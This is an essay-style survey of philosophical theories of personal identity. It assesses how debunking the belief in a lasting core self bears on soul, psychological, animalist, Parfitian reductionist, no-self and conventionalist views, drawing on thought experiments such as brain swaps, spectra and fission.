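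Step 3 is plausible for people who have never thought much about the subject. It doesn't apply to a philosopher who accepts a core because of an argument, unless that argument relies on the same intuition. Some people may also have no belief in a core to undermine. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Jay Garfield's *Losing Ourselves* criticizes him for inferring that we instinctively believe in a self from the fact that we can imagine having someone else's body. The reviewer argues that imagining something when given a precise script doesn't show that you believed it all along. Similarly, experiments that define the true self for their participants don't show that the participants already believed in one.

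The argument is strong against people who believe in a core because it seems natural. It gives them reason to suspend judgement, but not to conclude, as Strohminger and colleagues do, that the true self is a fiction. To go further, a debunker could use Struhl's rule that we shouldn't believe in more things than we need. It is unclear whether this rule counts against continuity, since one lasting Nadia may well be simpler than millions of momentary ones. But a core would be an extra thing to believe in on either view.

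## Which theories of personal identity lose support, and how can their defenders reply?

Debunking an intuition weakens a theory only to the extent that the theory relies on it. This can weaken even theories that reject souls, because philosophers have defended most of them by appealing to intuitions about brain transplants, duplicates and people who split in two.

### From memory to a soul

Joseph Butler and Thomas Reid, two eighteenth-century critics of Locke, believed that each person is a single substance that lasts through life. Butler accused Locke of a "wonderful mistake" in making identity depend on consciousness of the past. An old woman who points to herself in a class photograph can remember sitting for it only if she is the girl who sat for it. Her memory therefore can't be what makes her that girl, though it may reveal that she is.

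The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) retells Reid's best-known objection to the view that memory makes someone the same person over time. A boy steals apples and later becomes an officer, who remembers the theft. The officer becomes an old general, who remembers his exploits as an officer but has forgotten the theft. On the memory view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy, which is impossible because identity is transitive.

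Neither Butler's objection nor Reid's relies on the intuition that people have cores, so debunking that intuition doesn't weaken them. But they count only against the memory theory. Locke's followers answered Reid by allowing overlapping chains of memories, like those linking the old lawyer to the student who paid the library fine. They answered Butler with "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. If surgeons copied an explorer's memory of walking in Antarctica into the woman's brain, she would quasi-remember a walk she never took. Even if both answers fail, the woman could still be the girl because the girl's body grew into hers. Butler and Reid needed a further argument to show that she is a lasting substance of the kind they had in mind.

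Locke's critics also argued that consciousness changes from moment to moment, so if identity consisted in it, nobody would survive until tomorrow or deserve punishment for what they did yesterday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Locke needs only a link of consciousness between the two times, not an unchanging consciousness. The argument also treats our habits of blame and self-concern as evidence of what persons are like, but as Parfit noted, we would have that self-concern whether or not it was justified.

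In the 1970s Roderick Chisholm revived Butler's view that a person stays the same in a strict sense, while a tree stays the same only in a loose sense, because we choose to count a succession of things as one. Suppose you face a painful operation without anaesthetic, and a drug will first remove all your memories. Chisholm thought you could sensibly ask whether the pain would be yours, and that no decision by your friends or a judge about what to call the patient could settle the question.

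Richard Swinburne imagined a surgeon who will put the two halves of your brain into two different bodies, then torture one of the resulting people and reward the other. The surgeon lets you choose beforehand which one will be tortured. You could know where every cell and memory would go and still not know which choice would spare you the torture. Swinburne concluded that there is a further fact about which of them would be you, and that a soul accounts for it.

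Chisholm and Swinburne rely on the sense that "Will it be me?" must have an answer. A debunker can explain that sense. An animal that plans by asking what will happen to it needs an answer every time, and in our ancestors' lives there always was one, because nobody ever split in two. So we would find it obvious that there must be an answer even if in some cases there were none.

Defenders of the soul could reply that they are directly aware of a lasting self. Introspection alone shows at most a present self, but Reid thought memory shows that the self lasts, because when he remembered a conversation from twenty years before, he also seemed to remember that he was the one who had it. But the woman with the explorer's memory would have the same impression and be wrong. Most of our memories come from our own lives, so we can usually trust this impression, but it is just as trustworthy if only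 an organism with a brain has lasted.

Defenders could also say that a designer, or some other common cause, makes our beliefs match the facts. If God gives each human body one soul for life, anyone who keeps track of bodies also keeps track of souls. People with independent reasons to believe in such a God can give this reply. It won't help someone who believed in souls only because the belief came naturally, since she no longer has a reason to think that each body has one soul for life. It is also odd that a designer who wanted us to know about our souls would leave so many lay Tibetans denying that they have a core.

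Debunking therefore weakens belief in a soul. It does less damage to anticriterialism, the view that psychological and physical continuity are evidence that a person has persisted but don't always guarantee it. An anticriterialist such as Merricks needn't believe that anything hidden in the woman has stayed the same.

### Who gets the money?

Psychological theories may also lose support, even though most of their supporters reject souls, because the usual case for them begins with an intuition about a story like the one Sydney Shoemaker told in 1963. Surgeons remove Brown's and Robinson's brains to operate on them, and an assistant mistakenly puts Brown's brain into Robinson's head. The patient wakes up with Robinson's body and Brown's memories and character. Most people want to say that he is Brown.

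In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Hummel (2018) argues that intuitions of this sort give almost no support to any theory, and supports this with two cases from Bernard Williams. In one, a machine swaps the psychologies of A and B. Beforehand, A selfishly asks that the person with B's body get $100,000 afterwards. If that person gets the money, he will remember making the request and be glad of it, so it looks as if A has moved into B's body. In the other, someone threatens to wipe your memories and then torture you. You are afraid, so it looks as if you stay with your body.

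But the torture case is just one half of the swap, with you in A's place. Williams connected the two by small steps:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes too.
3. He gets invented memories.
4. The memories and character he gets fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, but B is left as he was.
6. B also gets A's memories and character.

If the person with A's body is going to be tortured, A has reason to be afraid at step 1, and no later step seems to give him a reason to stop being afraid.

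Hummel objects that when the patient with B's body says "I got what I chose", he is assuming that he is the one who chose. As the philosopher Harold Noonan pointed out, a patient who believed that people go with their bodies would say that he only seemed to remember choosing. We can't rely on how pleased he is either, because he might feel the same about someone else's choice. Finally, our intuitions about the swap case and the torture case contradict each other, although the cases don't seem to differ in any relevant way. Hummel concludes that these intuitions don't track facts about identity, and that beliefs based on them are unjustified.

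That conclusion may be a little too strong, because one of two conflicting intuitions may still be reliable. But until we have some other reason to decide which one, neither the swap nor the torture case helps us choose between a psychological theory and a bodily one.

In a 1987 paper, Mark Johnston proposed an explanation of why the swap seems possible. Robinson discusses it in detail in *Human Beings, Human Animals, and Mentalistic Survival*. You aren't aware of the brain processes that let you see and think. Johnston thinks we mistake this lack of awareness for a lack of such processes, and so picture the self as a "bare locus" of consciousness that could turn up anywhere. He suspects that even philosophers who reject this picture are influenced by it when they judge imaginary cases. Robinson notes that in Locke's famous case a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body, although Locke was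 arguing that having the same soul doesn't make someone the same person.

If Johnston is right, psychological theories owe some of their appeal to a belief in something very like a core, and debunking that belief weakens those theories too. His explanation works well for machines that transfer memories by radio, but less well for Brown, since a brain is a physical thing and most people now know that we think with it.

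Johnston thinks that a person can survive a brain transplant. He asks what we could be tracking when we recognize each other so easily every day. He answers that we track human beings, who are normally made of the same matter as an animal but could survive as just a living brain. On this view, copying your memories into another brain would not move you there, just as copying your fingerprints would not. Robinson replies that Johnston still needs the intuition that nobody's mind can outlive them. Johnston also assumes from the start that the things we track are organisms or organs, which rules out anything that lasts exactly as long as a mental life.

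### Can we trust imaginary cases at all?

In a 1998 paper, "Exceptional Persons", Tamar Gendler argued that our everyday ways of applying the idea of a person lead us into error in imaginary cases. Her objection applies to almost every story in this debate. In real life, a person's body, memories and character stay together, so we can recognize people by any of these without knowing which of them, if any, makes someone the same person. Similarly, a shopkeeper may reliably recognize banknotes by their colour and feel until she meets an excellent forgery. *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity* objects in its abstract that she mishandles her central example.

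In *Personal identity and thought-experiments* (2002), Gendler extended the argument to stories of people dividing, and claimed that our judgements are likely to be unreliable when a case separates things that normally go together. Evolutionary history adds to this worry, since our ancestors never encountered such cases.

Meier (2022), in *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*, compares thought experiments about personal identity with laboratory experiments. The result of a good experiment should depend only on what is being tested, so scientists change one thing at a time. A story about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a replica on Mars changes many things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produces our reaction. A story about diverting a runaway trolley avoids this problem because we know how railway switches work, so it can test our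 moral judgement alone. But nobody knows whether surgeons could divide a whole brain and have both halves work. Meier also notes that, more than three centuries after Locke, opponents still draw different conclusions from the same story.

*Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) defends the method against the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, one of its best-known critics, by treating thought experiments as mental models. Shaun Nichols thinks we might learn something from imaginary cases as long as they don't use the word "I", because that word makes our imagination respond in a peculiar way, as Omoge (2023) explains in *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity*. This might explain the clash between the swap case, which is about A and B, and the torture case, which is about you. Williams considered this explanation and rejected it. He thought you fear the torture because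 you accept that losing your memories wouldn't stop you feeling pain.

Parfit says he uses such cases to discover what we believe, so it doesn't matter that nobody could carry them out. This is a good defence of using the cases to study our beliefs, but not of treating those beliefs as evidence of what persons really are.

Psychological theories also draw support from our judgments about punishment. If you commit a crime and a surgeon moves your cerebrum, the upper part of your brain, into another body, it seems right to punish the patient who remembers the crime and planned to enjoy the proceeds. But the philosopher Eric Olson distinguishes being numerically the same from being the same for practical purposes, such as blame and compensation. We might have good reason to treat the patient as the criminal even if he is someone else. So psychological theories may be right about whom to blame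 or care about, but debunking weakens them as theories of when a person persists.

### The animal in your chair

Olson lists Paul Snowdon, Peter van Inwagen and himself as animalists, who think that we are human organisms, with Parfit, Johnston and Shoemaker on the other side. The standard argument, as *Another Argument for Animalism* presents it, doesn't require anyone to imagine surgery:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
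2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. So you are that animal.

Few people would deny step 1. Anyone who denies step 2 has to explain why porpoises can think but human animals can't. Anyone who denies step 3 has to accept that there are at least two thinkers in your chair, and then say which of them owns your car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that you would have trouble finding out which thinker you are, because if you concluded that you were the one that isn't an animal, the animal would reason the same way and be wrong.

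Shoemaker denies that human animals think. Others say that you and the animal are two things made of the same matter, like a statue and a piece of marble. The marble existed before the statue and could outlast it, so they can't be identical. Larkin, in *Persons, Animals, and Bodies*, asks why the scales don't show two tons if the statue and the marble each weigh one. The usual answer is that they share a single weight. A person and an animal might likewise share a single set of thoughts, though it still sounds strange to say that two beings are thinking them.

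This strangeness is also an intuition, and it concerns how matter divides into objects, a subject on which Korman's troglodytes seemed to do as well as we do. So the animalist's argument relies on a suspect intuition. Larkin also thinks the argument supports more than animalists want. If it shows that you are an animal, a similar argument shows that you are a body that will still exist as a corpse.

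Stephan Blatti argues in *Another Argument for Animalism* that we must be animals because our ancestors were. This looks like direct support for animalism from evolutionary theory. Someone might object that our animal ancestors evolved into something new, namely persons. Blatti replies that biologists recognize no such stage after *Homo sapiens*, and that becoming a person may be like becoming a bodybuilder, which an animal can do without turning into a different thing. Another objection is that there are two kinds of parent, since animals are the parents of animals and the persons associated with them are the parents of persons. Blatti answers that a crowd would then contain twice as many parents as it seems to.

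But biologists claim that human organisms descend from earlier organisms. Someone who thinks that the woman in the photograph example is made of the same matter as an organism, without being identical to it, can accept everything biologists say about her ancestry. This view does imply that the crowd contains too many parents, but that is the problem of too many thinkers again. So we can't tell from evolutionary theory alone whether we are organisms.

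Animalism still comes out somewhat stronger, because the main objection to it relies on the intuition that you would go with your transplanted cerebrum, and that objection is weaker if we can't trust the intuition. Even David DeGrazia, who defends a biological view, admits that this intuition is a problem for it.

A better objection uses a real case instead of an imagined one. McGee (2016) discusses McMahan's argument from conjoined twins who share a single body but have separate heads, brains and mental lives, and who can tell us that their thoughts differ. There seem to be two people and only one organism, so at least one of the twins isn't that organism. An animalist could reply that the twins are two organisms that share most of their organs, but would have to defend that on biological grounds.

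### From Derek Parfit to Greta Garbo

Parfit uses his Combined Spectrum to argue that the question "Will it be me?" does not always have an answer. He builds up to this spectrum with two simpler ranges of cases.

In the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon can flip any number of switches in Parfit's brain, each of which replaces a few of his memories and traits with Napoleon's. Flipping one switch surely wouldn't end his existence, and it is hard to believe that flipping one more ever would. If it never would, he would survive even when none of his psychology was left. In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace anywhere from 1 per cent to all of his cells with exact duplicates. Similar reasoning suggests that he would survive even with an entirely new brain and body.

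In each of these ranges, one could just about accept that Parfit survives throughout. That is harder to accept in the Combined Spectrum, where his cells and his psychology change together. At the near end, scientists do nothing. A little further along, they replace a few cells, and the person who wakes up has eyes slightly more like Greta Garbo's, a few apparent memories of her life and a new enjoyment of acting. Near the far end, only a few of Parfit's cells and habits remain. At the far end, the scientists destroy him and make a replica of Garbo, as she was at thirty, out of new matter, and this person clearly isn't Parfit.

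Either there is a sharp line somewhere, so that replacing a few more cells makes the difference between Parfit's survival and his death, or in the middle of the range there is no answer to whether the person is Parfit. Parfit finds a sharp line too hard to believe, especially as nobody could ever discover where it was. Asking the resulting people wouldn't help, since in these cases we can't trust what someone believes about who she is. He concludes that reductionism is true, meaning that if we know how many cells and which memories remain, we know everything there is to know.

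Someone who believes in souls could accept a sharp line without contradiction. Some philosophers think even a heap of sand has an exact minimum size that nobody can discover. The sense that a few cells couldn't matter so much is also an intuition, and Goldman's explanation of why gradual series puzzle us applies to it too. So as an argument about identity, the Combined Spectrum is open to the same suspicion as the cases it is meant to replace.

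However, Parfit also describes evidence that would have supported a separate self. If our memories and character depended on an indivisible soul, surgeons might replace more and more of a brain without affecting either, until at some critical point both changed completely. We have no evidence of this, and a great deal of evidence that psychology depends on the brain and can be lost bit by bit. This part of the argument doesn't depend on any judgement about who would survive. It counts strongly against a soul that carries our psychology, though not against one with no observable effects.

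The argument counts less against a core in the everyday sense. A woman's deep kindness can last from childhood to old age even if a surgeon could have removed it one cell at a time. The argument shows at most that such a core wouldn't be all-or-nothing.

### What happens when a person divides?

Parfit's other argument starts from real operations in which surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two upper halves of the brain. Each half mostly controls the opposite hand and sees the opposite side of the field of view. In a simplified version of the tests psychologists then ran, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and is asked what colour he can see. One hand writes "Red" and the other writes "Blue". In a real case, a patient held a pipe out of sight in his left hand. That hand began to write "PIPE", but after two letters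 the other half of the brain seemed to take over and finish the word as "PENCIL". The left hand then crossed out the ending and drew a pipe.

From this, Parfit builds up to a case of complete division:

- You would survive if surgeons moved your whole brain into the body of your identical twin.
- People have survived with half of their brain destroyed.
- So you would survive if surgeons moved half of your brain into your twin's body and destroyed the other half.
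- Now suppose that you have two such twins and each of them gets half of your brain. Both of the people who wake up have your character and seem to remember your life.

It is hard to believe that you would die, because either half of your brain would have been enough for you to survive, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. It is also hard to see why you would be one of the two people and not the other, since both have an equal claim. But you can't be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them Lefty and Righty and supposes that only Lefty is hungry. If you were both, you would be hungry and not hungry at the same time.

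Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by saying two people shared your body all along, and the surgeons merely separated them. Others say you survive only if there is just one successor, which implies that you could save your own life by having half your brain destroyed. Parfit thinks each resulting person would have nearly everything you care about in ordinary survival. He concludes that whether either of them is *you* isn't what matters. Gendler rejects this conclusion because it relies on our judgements about a case that separates things that normally occur together.

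The argument about identity may not refute a core, because it depends on the transplant intuition and so is no more reliable than the stories about Brown and Robinson. Someone who believes in souls can also say that your soul would go with one half of your brain, though neither resulting person could ever find out which of them had it. If your core is only a deep character, both people could have it, along with everything else that made you the sort of person you were.

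The real operations are better evidence. After one, a patient can see red without being aware of seeing blue, and also see blue without being aware of seeing red, so one person has two separate groups of experiences at once. Parfit argues that we can't explain why the experiences in each group belong together just by saying that a single self has them, since the same person has both groups. This doesn't prove that the patient has no soul, but it removes one reason for thinking that he needs one.

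### If nobody has a self

Debunking strengthens the milder no-self view, on which a person is a series of linked mental states and events. One obvious objection to this view is that we seem to have something unchanging inside us, and debunking explains why it would seem that way even if we didn't. The view still needs positive support, such as evidence that our psychology depends on a brain that can lose its abilities one at a time. The Tibetan monks' fear of death doesn't count against the view, since people can fear death while being wrong about what they are.

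Debunking gives little support to the stronger version, on which persons don't exist. One could reach that view from the Combined Spectrum by adding a principle Parfit discusses, that nothing exists unless there is a definite answer, in every conceivable case, to whether it has persisted. But the same principle would also rule out nations, trees and ladders, and someone who believes in those has little reason to apply it only to persons.

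### Can a belief make itself true?

Only conventionalists can reply that our habit of treating the woman as the girl in the photograph helps to make her that girl. In a 2004 paper, David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller argue that persons consist partly of conventions, some of which are built into how each conscious being thinks of itself. We usually don't notice these conventions, because in ordinary life everyone agrees about them. If this is right, it doesn't matter that evolution gave us the habit without regard to any independent fact about persistence, because there is no such fact.

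Williams objected that conventions can't determine whether a person survives. Suppose A is afraid that the person with his body will be tortured. A is unlikely to feel any better if a committee decides that this person will no longer count as A. Parfit similarly thinks that if we drew an arbitrary line in the Combined Spectrum, it would be irrational to regard the case just before the line as ordinary survival and the case just after it as death. A conventionalist could answer that the relevant conventions are much more entrenched than a committee's decision and include the fear itself.

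Hummel makes a different objection, that a belief can be debunked even when the facts it concerns depend on our attitudes. If you form a belief about your community's conventions by tossing a coin, the belief is unjustified, even though the conventions are up to the community. Different attitudes also suggest different answers about who persists, so if attitudes settle the matter, we need to know which ones count. We may hold the cobbler with the prince's memories responsible for what the prince did, but parents go on loving a child whatever happens to her memories, and a man whose illness has destroyed his personality still owns his house.

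Conventionalism nevertheless gains support, at least in ordinary cases where nearly all our attitudes agree. It can explain why belief in continuity is true in those cases, and why people disagree about machines that nobody has built. But it doesn't explain how belief in a core could be true. A community could decide which of a woman's traits count as who she really is, but if she had none of those traits as a girl, believing that she did wouldn't make it true.
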